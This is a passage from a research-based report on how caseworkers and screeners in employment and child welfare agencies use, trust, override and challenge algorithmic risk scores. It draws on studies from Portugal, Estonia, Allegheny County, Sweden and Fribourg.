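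A loss of confidence would be useful if it mostly affected ratings that were wrong. The 2024 paper comes closer to testing this because it compares the final assessments with what happened to the jobseekers. It concentrates on college education. The model tended to predict a higher risk for college-educated people, but counsellors tended to revise their ratings downwards. The analysis covers 5,728 cases that the model had rated high-risk.

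When SHAP listed college education among the reasons for a high rating, counsellors' final assessments were about 14 percentage points less accurate than in comparable cases at the centres without explanations. The gap was 3.5 points when SHAP listed only other factors. Wan and colleagues therefore attribute a loss of about 10 points to showing counsellors a factor about which they held a conflicting belief.

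Overrides account for most of the loss. When the list included college education, overrides were about 19 points less accurate than overrides of similar cases without an explanation. At the centres without explanations, high ratings that counsellors overrode were generally 43 points less likely to end in a correct assessment than those they kept, but the gap was only 16 points in cases where college education would have been on the list. So the counsellors' belief had some value, and they seem to have overridden high ratings more successfully in these cases when nobody pointed out the disagreement. Wan and colleagues suggest that the explanation drew attention to the disputed factor and away from other relevant facts.

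Counsellors who kept the high rating became about 0.17 points more confident on the five-point scale when they saw college education on the list, but their decisions were no more accurate.

These results come from only six centres, so differences between the centres could explain part of them. Wan and colleagues reply that such differences are unlikely to produce an effect on confidence that grows as the match improves. Their argument is reasonable, but an experiment with more centres would settle the matter better. Most of the follow-up year also fell in the pandemic, when a counsellor's experience of who finds work may have been a worse guide than normal. The researchers accept that staff elsewhere may know something useful that the model lacks, in which case the disagreement could improve decisions. An agency cannot tell beforehand whether it will.

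### Accuracy and trust across many experiments

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies that measured how accurately people classified cases. People who received a model's advice with an explanation did better than people who received no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who received the advice alone by only 0.09. If the standard deviation of participants' accuracy is 10 percentage points, advice with an explanation adds about five correct decisions per 100 compared with no help, and the explanation accounts for about one of those five.

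The average effect of explanations may be overstated because it depends on a few studies with a high risk of bias. In those studies, explanations added 0.28 standard deviations. When Haag left them out, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. In the studies with a low risk of bias, explanations added 0.05, which could easily be due to chance. Lists of contributing factors, such as those SHAP produces, added 0.11, while explanations of what would have changed the result added nothing, but the differences between types could also be due to chance.

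Explanations may help in some tasks and do harm in others even though the average effect is near zero, and the results did vary between studies. Haag suggests that an explanation has to suit the task. For example, a list of factors might help someone spot a faulty record but slow down someone who needs a quick yes or no. The analysis excludes studies in which people saw an explanation only after finishing a task, so it has little bearing on whether staff who study explained cases for a year would judge new ones better.

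The findings on trust are slightly more favourable. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. The paper calls this "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but it is weak on the paper's own scale and corresponds to about 4% of the variation in trust. Results also varied between the studies more than chance would explain. A correlation of this size is consistent with the experiment with Dutch police officers, in which short explanations had no significant effect on trust.

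Other things may matter more than explanations, such as who made the tool. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna where residents helped create a tool that calculated their carbon footprint. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the calculation, but it hardly affected their wish to use the tool. They trusted it mainly because they believed it was made by researchers rather than a company looking for profit.

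Explanations can increase trust without improving decisions. Suppose caseworkers in the invented agency receive 100 flags, of which 50 are right. Without explanations, they follow 40 of the right flags and 30 of the wrong ones. They override the other 20 wrong flags, so they make 60 correct decisions. With explanations, the flags look better founded, and staff follow 45 right ones and 35 wrong ones. They now follow 80 flags instead of 70, and would probably report more trust in the tool if surveyed. But they still make 60 correct decisions, 45 by following right flags and 15 by overriding wrong ones.

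Explanations would improve accuracy here only if they made staff more willing to follow correct flags than incorrect ones. A local explanation often can't do this, because SHAP calculates it from the same record as the score. A second man might have the same file as the warehouse worker but no promise of a job. The software would give both men the same score and explanation. The flag would be right for one and wrong for the other, and the caseworker could find out which only by talking to them.

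The exception is a mistake in the record, which an explanation can reveal. Explanations may therefore help more in agencies whose records more often contain errors that staff can recognize. None of the pooled results measures this directly.

### What staff ask for

Experiments show how explanations affect decisions but are less useful for finding out what staff lack in their daily work. Weitz and colleagues held a one-day workshop with two employment consultants and three case managers, all women from the same department of the Estonian fund with at least three years' experience. The participants described a working day with six to eight client meetings, listed their problems with OTT, and designed paper versions of a better screen.

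The participants already trusted OTT. They said that its predictions mostly agreed with their own and that they had faith in its developers. But they could not interpret the factors on the screen, and one said that she would not mention a prediction in a meeting because she could not explain the reasons for it to her client. They rarely used OTT's information when talking to clients, so their trust was fairly high but their practical reliance was low. Their grounds for trust also call for some caution, because a consultant who trusts a tool for agreeing with her has learned little about the cases in which either of them is wrong.

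They asked for a few sentences of text they could open when needed, and no more charts. "I'm glad when I can just read some text," one said. They also wanted suggestions they could transfer to the client's action plan with one click, and a way to correct the tool using their own knowledge of the situation.

The draft explanations show how readily people treat a factor's contribution to a prediction as a cause. For a client without a driving licence in a rural area, one draft said that having no licence statistically lowers the chances of finding a job in such areas. Another said that it is harder for the client to find a job because fewer workplaces are within reach. This causal explanation is plausible, and a consultant may well know it to be true of her district, but the statistical pattern alone does not establish it. Software that produced such sentences automatically would give staff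 a reason that nobody had checked.

Some participants said afterwards that they better understood how OTT supported them, and one thought she would use it more. A single workshop with five people cannot show that such an event changes behaviour or improves decisions.

Danish caseworkers had more basic doubts about a model that the country's labour market agency had developed to predict long-term unemployment. *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021) describes an autumn 2019 workshop with about 35 caseworkers from different public services, and later interviews with five who specialized in job placement. Caseworkers struggled to understand the prediction, and its value was unclear both to them and to unemployed people. A better list of factors would not resolve the doubt about value, because a caseworker has little use for the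 reasons behind a high score if she does not know what to do differently for that person.

Participants thought AI could help them persuade others, such as when asking managers for extra resources in a difficult case or justifying a particular programme to an unemployed person. In both situations, there is a risk that people may cite a score as evidence for claims it doesn't support. Flügge and colleagues also emphasize that casework is collaborative. Caseworkers depend on each other's notes and ask colleagues for advice when they are stuck. Explanations shown to one person at a screen may therefore not reach the meeting where staff discuss the case.

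The German employment service is at an earlier stage. Bauer, Mühlbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Integration in Public Sector AI*, interviewed caseworkers while designing a prototype that matches jobseekers with jobs. A central theme was how to gain efficiency without losing citizens' trust. The researchers treat explainability as a condition for human oversight, but so far this is a design principle, and they have no results on decisions. Caseworkers may find a matching tool easier to judge than a risk score, because they can read the advertisement for a suggested job and see whether it suits the client, whereas the accuracy of a risk score becomes known only later.

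Staff can understand a tool well and still have doubts about it. In a 2018 process evaluation of Allegheny County's child welfare screening tool, the consultancy Hornby Zeller Associates found that staff understood the tool well but had mixed confidence in it. Staff who know that a tool makes errors, and which facts it leaves out, have good reason to withhold some confidence, so their doubts need not mean that training has failed.

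### Whether simpler models solve the problem

Some researchers argue that agencies should avoid the difficulty by using models that people can understand without a separate explanation, such as a points system. Suppose the invented agency gives a jobseeker two points for being over 50, one for having no vocational qualification and one for coming from warehouse work, and flags anyone with three or more. The warehouse worker has four points. His caseworker can add them up and see that he would still be flagged without the point for warehouse work, but not without the two points for his age.

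A points system shows the caseworker the calculation itself, so she can find a wrong entry more easily, and anyone who objects to a rule can see exactly what the rule is. SHAP, by contrast, gives only a simplified account of a complex model's calculation, and an extra input can change that account without changing the score.

She still lacks most of what she needs to know. The points do not show how often the flags are wrong for people like this man, or that age causes unemployment, and they do not account for the job he has been promised. In the Portuguese service, a simple rule that gave graduates extra points would have shown the disputed factor even more clearly than SHAP did.

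A simple model may also match staff's beliefs more closely. Wan and colleagues needed 62 terms to model an individual counsellor's ratings and 145 to model the algorithm's. Part of this difference may arise because each counsellor supplied far fewer cases, and the statistical method retains fewer terms when it has less data. If people do judge by a few prominent characteristics, a model built on the same few will seem sensible to them, including in cases where those characteristics make both staff and the model wrong.

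Poland's profiling system used fixed rules, according to the classification that Bauer and colleagues take from the OECD, yet counsellors accepted even profiles they knew to be wrong. Simple rules were evidently not enough to make staff act on their doubts, although this does not show how clearly counsellors could see the rules or how much time they had.

A simple model won't necessarily increase trust either. Atf and Lewis quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her co-authors, who favour simple models but say they may create distrust as well as trust, because they let users judge whether trust is justified. Helping users make that judgement is a better reason to choose a simple model than the hope that they will accept it more readily. It is still uncertain whether simple models lead to better decisions. Haag could not compare them with complex models that come with explanations,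 because most of the studies used explanations that researchers had added to a finished model.

If a simple model is about as accurate as a complex one on the agency's own cases, there is little reason to prefer the complex one, because the simple one is easier to check. But if the simple model misses many more people in need, the agency has to weigh the harm to those people against the gain in clarity.

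### What to put into training and on the screen

Wan and colleagues recommend that agencies train staff in a tool's general principles and shortcomings, and explicitly discourage them from reading an explanation as an account of causes. They also suggest showing staff the characteristics and outcomes of past cases. In the invented agency, a trainer could hand out 20 old files, ask caseworkers to predict who stayed unemployed, and then reveal the tool's scores and the actual outcomes. Staff would see that about half the flags were wrong. If the trainer chose the files well, staff would also see which kinds of cases the tool handles badly.

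Patterns that contradict professional experience need special attention. A counsellor who sees "college education" among the reasons for a high risk cannot tell whether this is a mistake, a peculiarity of the graduates who register with the service, or a change in the labour market. Wan and colleagues propose that staff learn how developers trained the model and why it might associate education with risk. They also want developers to learn what staff believe, so that each side can put forward evidence. The counsellors in their experiment received no feedback on the accuracy of their judgements. Regular feedback would show them which of their disagreements with the model were justified.

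The warehouse worker's caseworker might see this on her screen: "Of 100 people with this score, about 42 were still unemployed after 12 months. The score uses records up to 3 March. It does not account for job offers, health or family circumstances." A second line could give the share of flags that turn out to be right for people with similar files. She could click once to see the factors behind the score, with a note that they describe the calculation and that changing one of them may not change the man's prospects. She would also need a field to record the promised job.

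The evidence for these elements is uneven.

| Element | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Advice with an explanation, where staff now have no help | Experiments find a clear gain in accuracy |
| A list of factors added to the advice | Experiments find little or no gain; the Portuguese field experiment found a loss where staff disagreed with a factor |
| Short texts on request | Five Estonian users asked for them; the workshop did not test decisions |
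| A field for what staff know about the case | The same five users asked for a way to give feedback; the workshop did not test decisions |
| The outcome, the date of the data and what they leave out | Proposal |
| The error rate for similar cases | Proposal |
| Training with past cases and outcomes, and a warning about causes | Proposal by Wan and colleagues |
| Regular feedback on outcomes | Proposal by Wan and colleagues |

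An agency that already records outcomes can test the proposals itself. It could introduce the new screen in some offices and keep the old one in others, as in the Portuguese study, but with more than six offices. It should then count over-reliance and under-reliance separately. It could also usefully ask staff how confident they are, provided it compares their answers with the outcomes. If confidence rises equally for right and wrong decisions, the new screen has made staff more confident without helping them choose.

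## When staff override a recommendation

An override is useful when the recommended action would probably do more harm than good in the case at hand. To judge this, a caseworker has to estimate how likely the tool's flag is to be right and weigh the harm of acting needlessly against the harm of failing to act. The score gives her a first estimate of that likelihood, which she can improve only if she knows something about the case that the score doesn't reflect.

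### The condition for a useful override

Suppose intensive support has a benefit B when given to someone who needs it and a cost C when given to someone who doesn't. Let p be the probability that the flagged person needs the support, given everything the caseworker knows. If she follows the flag, the expected benefit is p × B and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. She should override the flag when the expected cost is larger, which happens when p is below C/(B + C).

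If the agency considers missing a person in need three times as bad as wasting a place, then B is 3, C is 1, and the caseworker should override flags with less than a 25% chance of being right. The warehouse worker's score is 0.42, so she should follow the flag if she knew only his score. But he has told her about the promised job. Of 1,000 people with his score, 420 will stay unemployed. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 have been promised a job, and only 10 of those will still be out of work after a year. His risk is then 10%, the expected benefit of a place is 0.3 and the expected cost is 0.9, so she should override the flag. Of the other 900 people, 410 will stay unemployed, or 46%, so she should follow their flags.

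The break-even point depends on how much harm each mistake does. In a fraud unit, managers might decide that investigating an innocent person does three times as much harm as catching an offender does good. With B = 1 and C = 3, an officer should override any flag with less than a 75% chance of being right. The officer should therefore override a flag with a 60% chance of being right, even though it is more likely to be right than wrong.

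The rule also applies to people without a flag. One in eight (12.5%) of the invented agency's unflagged jobseekers will need help, which is below 25%, so it makes sense to leave them in the ordinary service by default. If one of them mentions that she is about to lose her childcare, and the caseworker thinks this raises her risk above 25%, she should get a place. When there are fewer places than people who would benefit, the caseworker should instead compare each person with whoever would otherwise get the place.

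So far the example has assumed that support helps the people who need it. Rambjer (2025) separates need from benefit in *Prediction versus Discretion*, a study of the Swedish employment service. The service wants to prioritise people at the highest risk and also to raise employment overall. Ranking people by risk serves both aims only if a programme's effect falls steadily as people's chances of finding work improve, which is unlikely to hold for everyone. So even if the tool predicted risk perfectly, a caseworker would still have some room to improve on it.

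### Private information, noise and bias

Staff sometimes know relevant facts that the tool lacks. Economists call this private information, and it is what makes an override worthwhile. Another reason staff depart from recommendations is noise, which is variation unrelated to the case. A caseworker may be stricter after a difficult meeting, or her colleague may have different habits. A third reason is bias, a consistent leaning for or against a group that the group's outcomes don't justify, as when a caseworker counts a man's age twice.

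Suppose a caseworker sees 100 people flagged for support, all with a score of 0.42, and overrides 20 of the flags. If she chooses the 20 at random, about eight of them will have needed the support. If she chooses people who have been promised jobs, only two will have needed it. If she chooses the 20 youngest, and age adds no information beyond the score, she again leaves about eight people without support they needed. Noise (the random choice) and bias (the choice by age) reduce her accuracy equally here, but the bias harms only the young.

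A researcher could in principle tell these apart by comparing the outcomes of overridden and followed flags with the same score, but the decision itself affects the outcome. If a woman finds work after intensive support, nobody can know whether she would have found it without that support. This is one form of the selective labels problem, in which researchers know the relevant outcome only for people whom staff treated in a certain way.

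Staff can also have good reasons to depart from an accurate score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that child welfare workers consider more than risk. A worker may trust the score and still decide against an investigation because the agency visited the family recently.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Some of the most detailed evidence on overrides comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. State law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse under the state's definition. For other reports, which mostly concern neglect, call screeners and their supervisors decide whether to send an investigator.

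*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how screeners worked before the tool. They could look up a family's history in the county's linked records, but they had little guidance on how to use it, and the county had no way to confirm that they had looked. They learned what happened to the children afterwards only in the rare cases of a death or near-death, so they had little opportunity to improve.

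In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It uses the same records to predict the risk that a child will be removed from home within two years if the county investigates. The records cover earlier reports, courts, jail and other county services. Race is not an input, although screeners can often see it in the records. The tool converts each child's risk to a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score among the children in the report. (The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and displayed the higher of the two scores.)

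For most reports, the screener sees the score as a number and decides for herself whether to investigate. If the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or under, the screen shows a high-risk notice instead. The county then investigates by default, and a supervisor has to approve any decision not to. Since November 2018, the screen has also shown a low-risk notice, which recommends against investigating, for some reports with low scores and no young children. A screener can override this notice without approval. This makes it easier to investigate a low-risk report than to close a high-risk one, which makes sense if missing a child in danger is a worse mistake than investigating unnecessarily.

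The investigators who visit the family do not see the score, so it does not directly influence their findings. Researchers can therefore use those findings to check the screening decision.

### Overrides of wrongly calculated scores

After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had calculated some scores from faulty data. When analysts recalculated the scores, most matched or nearly matched those on the screen, but some differed enough to add or remove the high-risk notice, which at that time read "mandatory screen-in". De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault to study whether staff had noticed when a score was wrong. They analysed 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017 on which staff had discretion.

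The tool clearly changed which families the county investigated. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, but among reports whose correct score belonged in the mandatory group, the rate rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards. Staff sometimes overrode the notice by not investigating. They did so for 34% of all reports that carried it and 43% of those that carried it by mistake. This was better than chance, but they still followed 57% of the wrong notices.

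Staff did better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. After visiting the families, investigators accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15% of the second. The extra investigations seem to have reached families with more serious problems.

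In this study, a score was wrong if it differed from what the model would have produced with correct data, whether or not the child was in danger. Screeners could open the same records and see the correct entries. The study is therefore good evidence that people can catch faults in a tool's data when they have independent access to that data, but weaker evidence that they can spot errors in a correctly calculated prediction, where no record contradicts the score.

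De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two further reasons for the result: staff had learned to read the raw records before the tool existed, and the tool displayed no explanation. A list of factors might have alerted screeners to the fault, because a family with a long history would have appeared to have none. But it might also have satisfied them enough to stop opening the original records.

### Whether experience matters

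If screeners caught the errors because they had once worked without the tool, that ability could disappear as new staff replace them. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, looked for signs of this among 76 Allegheny screeners. Eleven were senior staff who had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the tool's launch. Sixteen were junior staff who had started later, and 49 were temporary.

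Junior screeners followed the score slightly more closely than senior ones. With other features of the report held constant, each extra point on the score was associated with a rise in the chance of an investigation of 1.1 percentage points for junior screeners and 0.8 for senior ones. From the bottom of the scale to the top, the chance rose by about 21 percentage points for junior screeners and 15 for senior ones. Senior screeners sent out investigators more often at every score.

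But junior staff were no worse at correcting the score. When the score was too low and the report carried no mandatory notice, all three groups were 14 or 15 points more likely to investigate than when the score was correct. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison covers less than two years, when new recruits still worked alongside people who had done the job without a tool. Agencies can't use it to predict what will happen once the last of those colleagues has left.

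Staff of every kind rarely corrected scores that were too high. Across all reports, they were only about four percentage points less likely to investigate when a score was too high than when it was right. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may care more about missing a child in danger than about making an unnecessary visit, or that overestimates may be harder to notice. The first explanation would fit the condition for a useful override, since a screener needs strong evidence to close a report if B is much larger than C. Under either explanation, human review gave families with inflated scores little protection. The study measures only how decisions followed the scores, so it doesn't show whether junior or senior staff made better decisions.

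### Racial disparities and the high-risk default

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 reports made between 2010 and 2019. Before the tool's launch, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving White children. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points after the launch. Among reports with similar characteristics and the same score, the gap was 6.4 points before the launch and narrowed by 3.1 points, or almost half. Among reports with scores of 18 to 20, most of which fall under the high-risk default, it narrowed by 6.0 points, or 65%.

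The gap in how often the county removed children from home within three months also shrank by about half. The fall was 1.7 points in the comparison that used abuse reports as a control group, and it was significant only at the 10% level.

The county could narrow the gap by missing more children, which would not be an improvement, so Rittenhouse and colleagues counted two kinds of apparent mistake. They counted a report as a missed case if staff closed it and the county removed a child within six months. They counted an investigation as unnecessary if no removal followed within six months or, on a second definition, if the investigator confirmed none of the allegations. The table shows the number of each per 1,000 reports.

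| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 15.0 | 11.7 | 30.2 | 27.0 |
| Investigations without a removal | 370 | 356 | 428 | 412 |
| Investigations that confirmed nothing | 217 | 178 | 248 | 202 |

Missed cases fell by 22% for White children and 11% for Black children, but in both groups this was about three fewer per 1,000 reports. The fall came from the reports with the highest scores, as expected, because the default makes staff investigate more of them. Among these reports, investigations without a removal became more common, although investigations that confirmed nothing became rarer. The effect on these families depends on whether an investigation that ends without a removal helps or harms them.

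The findings suggest that some of the earlier discretion was bias or noise. The racial gap also varied less between individual screeners after the tool launched. But the study compares periods before and after a change, so other events could have contributed. Removals are also themselves decisions by the agency and a court. The overall gap in investigations partly widened again in later years, but the reduction among the highest-scoring cases lasted. Two of the three researchers built the tool, which they disclose.

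How much of the remaining gap is bias depends on which reports are compared. Cheng and Chouldechova studied reports from 2019, after the county had fixed the data fault. At the same score, screeners were 5.5 points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child. With detailed controls for the type of allegation, the people involved, the supervisor and the month, the difference fell to 0.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. This makes it less likely that screeners were reacting to race directly, but they could still have treated Black families more harshly in effect by giving weight to circumstances that are more common among them. Cheng and Chouldechova also accept that the historical records may be racially biased.

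### A field trial without a default

In another American county, Grimon and Mills tested a similar score that came with no default. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five people reviewed the reports that had arrived since their last meeting. For a random set of families, the team could open a score from 1 to 20 that again estimated the risk of removal within two years. Teams were free to ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of these decisions.

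The 21% fall in admissions for child injuries came without any rise in the overall number of investigations. On a wider index of harm built from hospital records, the average improvement was small (0.05 standard deviations), but fewer children were in the worst 1%. Hospital records are a better test than removals because the child protection agency doesn't decide who is admitted.

With the tool, the teams directed more of their investigations towards children at greater risk of harm, but they were no more likely to investigate children with high scores than without it. Grimon and Mills analysed the discussion notes to find out what had changed. Teams with the score seem to have paid more attention to information it didn't cover, such as who lived in the household and how the family's circumstances had changed. The gains were largest in complex reports, including those on which staff had expressed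 uncertainty. The score probably helped by saving teams from piecing together the family's history, so they could spend their few minutes on the current allegation.

The tool estimates how likely each child is to be removed from home, but staff may also have considered how much an investigation would help. One more investigation might add little for a family with a long record, a high score and a social worker who already visits every week. It might do much more for a child with a moderate score whose mother has just moved in with a violent partner.

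Access to the score was random, so the fall in injuries is strong evidence that the tool helped these teams. The reason it helped is less certain because the explanation rests on patterns in written notes. Grimon and Mills could not legally or practically let the tool decide alone, so they estimated what would have happened if it had. In their simulations, staff with the score did better than the score alone at reducing harm and treating groups equally. The results on race need particular care because Black children made up only 4% of the sample. The trial is also part of a research programme led by two of the people who built the Allegheny tool.

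### Bail judges and Swedish caseworkers

Research on American bail decisions is less favourable to discretion. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations about defendants awaiting trial. According to Rambjer's summary, the judges' discretion on average made decisions less accurate at predicting misconduct.

Judges have less room to improve on a tool than child protection teams do. Rambjer classes bail as a pure prediction problem because detention prevents the most misconduct among the defendants most likely to commit it. A judge who wants to prevent misconduct can therefore do better than the tool only by predicting better. Judges can observe a defendant's manner in court, which is information the tool lacks, but this helps only if it predicts what the defendant will do. Overrides can also introduce bias. Cheng and Chouldechova describe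 a study of Kentucky by the economist Alex Albright, in which judges overrode the recommended lenient terms more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar White defendants.

The Swedish employment service gives caseworkers more scope, because its tool predicts who will find work, not who would benefit from a programme. The tool recommends either independent job search or a programme, such as coaching or vocational training. Rambjer used records from 2022 to estimate what would have happened if caseworkers had always followed its recommendations. Jobseekers book remote meetings without knowing which caseworker they will meet, so each caseworker gets roughly the same mix of people. Differences in results between caseworkers should therefore come from their decisions.

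The method compares outcomes among the people whom caseworkers leave to search alone. Suppose two caseworkers each see 100 jobseekers and send 40 of them to programmes. Of the 60 who search alone, 36 find work in the first caseworker's group and 33 in the second's. The first caseworker has done better at sending the neediest people to programmes, because those she left to search alone turned out to be more employable. The comparison avoids part of the selective labels problem because it requires no assumption about how well the programmes work.

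By this measure, caseworkers did worse than the tool would have done. The employment rate among people searching alone was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if caseworkers had strictly followed the tool. Only 20% of caseworkers outperformed it. Jobseekers whose caseworkers deviated more often were also less likely to find work overall, so on average the overrides improved neither the targeting of support by need nor its effectiveness.

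Poor prediction seems to be only part of the explanation. Caseworkers had to record why they departed from a programme recommendation. When they gave the person's good prospects as the reason, the people they chose found work more often than a random selection would have. Caseworkers could evidently recognize employable people to some extent, although beating a random draw is much easier than beating the tool. Rambjer concludes that they were probably pursuing other aims as well. A caseworker might, for example, prefer to give a place to someone who asks for it.

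The tool recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their prospects of finding work justified. Caseworkers partly corrected this by overriding the tool and sending more natives to programmes, but employment among natives then fell, while employment among immigrants stayed the same.

Earlier research on employment services is of limited help in judging these results. Rambjer notes that studies using Flemish and German data found algorithmic predictions valuable but did not account for how caseworkers' own decisions had affected the outcomes. The Swedish study does account for this, but it is still a working paper about one tool, and its estimate of what the tool would have achieved depends on extrapolating from differences between caseworkers.

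### Why the results differ

The child protection trial and the Swedish study seem to contradict each other because they make different comparisons. Grimon and Mills mainly compare staff who have a tool with staff who don't. Rambjer compares staff who have a tool with the tool on its own, as do Angelova, Dobbie and Yang. Suppose staff in an office get 60 out of 100 decisions right unaided and 65 with a tool, while the tool alone would get 70 right. The first kind of study would correctly find that the tool helps staff, and the second would correctly find that staff make the tool's results worse.

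Some of the conflict is real, however, since the simulations for the child protection trial favour staff with the tool over the tool alone. The kind of information that staff had may explain much of this difference. A child protection score summarizes the past, so a caller's account of what happened yesterday gives staff new, specific information that the model lacks. A Swedish jobseeker, by contrast, has already entered her occupation and other details in a form that feeds the tool. One remote meeting may largely repeat what the score contains, and in that case the caseworker's judgement adds noise.

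The child protection teams also discussed each family together, and the tool reduced inequalities between groups more when the teams were larger. Discussion could cancel out some individual whims, but the Swedish meetings involve only one caseworker and one jobseeker. To find out whether teamwork or better information matters more, researchers would have to vary them separately, for instance by having pairs of caseworkers decide a random half of the cases.

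In both Allegheny and Sweden, staff had little chance to learn which of their overrides had been right, so experience did not teach them when to trust their own judgement over the score. Allegheny's screeners rarely heard what happened to a child. In the Swedish service, each follow-up meeting goes to whichever caseworker is allocated to that slot, so a caseworker will seldom meet the same jobseeker again.

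These differences should affect how hard an agency makes it to override a recommendation. Requiring a supervisor's approval to override the default suits cases in which staff mostly add noise or bias to the score, as may have been true of Allegheny's highest-risk reports before 2016. It would be a mistake where staff regularly have decisive information. Grimon and Mills estimate that the results of the trial would probably have been worse if teams had been required to investigate every high score.

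### Blame and the Fribourg experiment

The condition for a useful override is based on harm to the public, but a caseworker also has her own position to consider. Suppose the agency still treats a missed person as three times as bad as a wasted place, while the caseworker fears a reprimand if she overrides a flag that turns out to be right. That mistake may feel 12 times as bad to her as a wasted place. Her break-even point is then 1/13, or about 8%, instead of 25%. She will send the warehouse worker to intensive support even though his risk is only 10%, because nobody will blame her for following the tool.

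Albright's research on bail fits this pattern. In Arni and Körtner's account of it, judges who follow a recommendation have some protection from blame if the defendant reoffends. They argue that a prediction can also remove that protection.

The experiment ran in the Swiss canton of Fribourg between October 2013 and February 2014, with 3,183 jobseekers and 86 caseworkers. After the first meeting, the caseworker answered questions about the jobseeker's motivation, applications and salary expectations, and estimated how long the jobseeker would be unemployed. The tool combined the answers with administrative data to make its own prediction. Each caseworker then saw the prediction on a coloured "barometer" for a random half of their clients. The tool recommended no action, so caseworkers had no formal recommendation to override and were free to decide how much effort to give each person.

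The canton had introduced the tool so that staff would spend more time on people with long predicted unemployment. Instead, staff became more likely to hold a second meeting within 30 days with people predicted to find work within about 90 days. They did not change how often they imposed sanctions or assigned programmes early on, or how many job applications they required. People with short predictions then left unemployment faster, with no sign that they took worse-paid jobs. The effects on people with longer predictions were small.

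The pattern appeared only when the barometer was on the screen, so cream-skimming, a familiar explanation in which staff concentrate on easy cases to get quick successes, does not seem to explain it. If caseworkers were cream-skimming, they should also have favoured people they themselves expected to find work soon, even without seeing a prediction, but those in the control group did not.

Arni and Körtner suggest that caseworkers feared blame. Supervisors in the Swiss system monitor how quickly people find work and discuss results with staff, although only 23% of caseworkers have written targets. Without a prediction, a caseworker can attribute a long spell of unemployment to the difficulty of the case. If the tool predicted 80 days and the person is still unemployed after 150, the delay looks like the caseworker's fault.

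They model this. Let b be the number of days the caseworker, having seen the prediction, expects the person to take to find work without extra effort from her, and let e be the fraction by which her effort shortens that time. If supervisors expect the person to find work within the predicted period d, she avoids blame when b × (1 − e) is no more than d, so she needs an effort of at least 1 − d/b. (In the full model, supervisors can allow some multiple of d.) If she expects 100 days and the tool predicts 80, she has to shorten the time by 20%. If the tool predicts 200 days instead, she is safe without extra effort. If she expects 300 days and the tool predicts 80, she would have to shorten the time by 73%. That may seem hopeless, so she has little reason to try.

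The model therefore implies that effort should rise most when the tool and the caseworker both expect a short spell, which is where early second meetings increased most. But Arni and Körtner developed the model to explain results they already had, and they did not measure fear of blame. A direct test would be to hide the predictions from supervisors in a random half of cases. If caseworkers in those cases still concentrated on people predicted to have short spells, fear of blame would not be the reason.

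The tool was not very accurate. In the field, its predictions explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, while the caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3%. Both were too optimistic on average, the tool by 65 days and the caseworkers by 82. The predictions still had some value as a second opinion, because about 60% of them differed from the caseworker's estimate in the direction of the actual result. Many caseworkers had resisted the project from the start, and largely refused to fill in its questionnaire until supervisors made it almost compulsory. They still gave more time to the people the tool rated as easy.

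## The right of staff to challenge a recommendation or the tool

The Fribourg caseworkers who refused to fill in the questionnaire were objecting to the tool itself, regardless of what it might predict for a particular jobseeker. They had no recommendation to override. Even when staff can override a recommendation, this changes only that decision and does not change the tool.

### Overrides, disputes and objections

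Staff can challenge a tool or its recommendations in three ways. They can override a recommendation in a single case, as the warehouse worker's caseworker did. They can dispute the data or reasoning behind a recommendation. Or they can object to the tool itself and ask the agency to change it, restrict it or stop using it.

Suppose the warehouse worker's file lists no vocational qualification, although he holds a forklift certificate that the agency counts as one. His caseworker has to dispute the entry, because if she only overrides the flag, the mistake will stay in his record and distort his next score. Now suppose she and her colleagues notice that most flags on recent immigrants are wrong. If they only override these flags one at a time, the people who could repair the model may never hear of the fault. Allegheny's screeners corrected many faulty scores case by case, which helped the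 children concerned but did not fix the database queries.

Staff can have a formal right to do any of these things and still be unable to use it in practice, and what they need in order to use it differs for each. Wagner et al. (2025) ask what options human reviewers have, what data they see, whether they have enough time and what liability they carry. Staff who dispute data or object to a tool also need someone who is required to answer them.

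| | Overriding one case | Disputing data or reasoning | Objecting to the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | To decide the case differently | To have a record corrected and the score recalculated | To take the matter to whoever can change or suspend the tool |
| Time | A few minutes in the interview | Enough to compare the file with original documents | Hours away from casework, to collect examples |
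| Access | The score, and what it leaves out | The inputs and where they came from | Error rates and outcomes for many cases |
| Protection | No penalty for a reasonable override that turns out badly | No penalty for holding up a case | No penalty for criticising a project that managers support |
| Who must reply | Nobody, unless a supervisor has to approve | Whoever maintains the data, before the decision takes effect | A named manager, in writing and by a fixed date |

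Agencies that describe their staff as being "in control" usually mean the first column. Even there, formal authority may be all that staff get.

### Poland's three profiles

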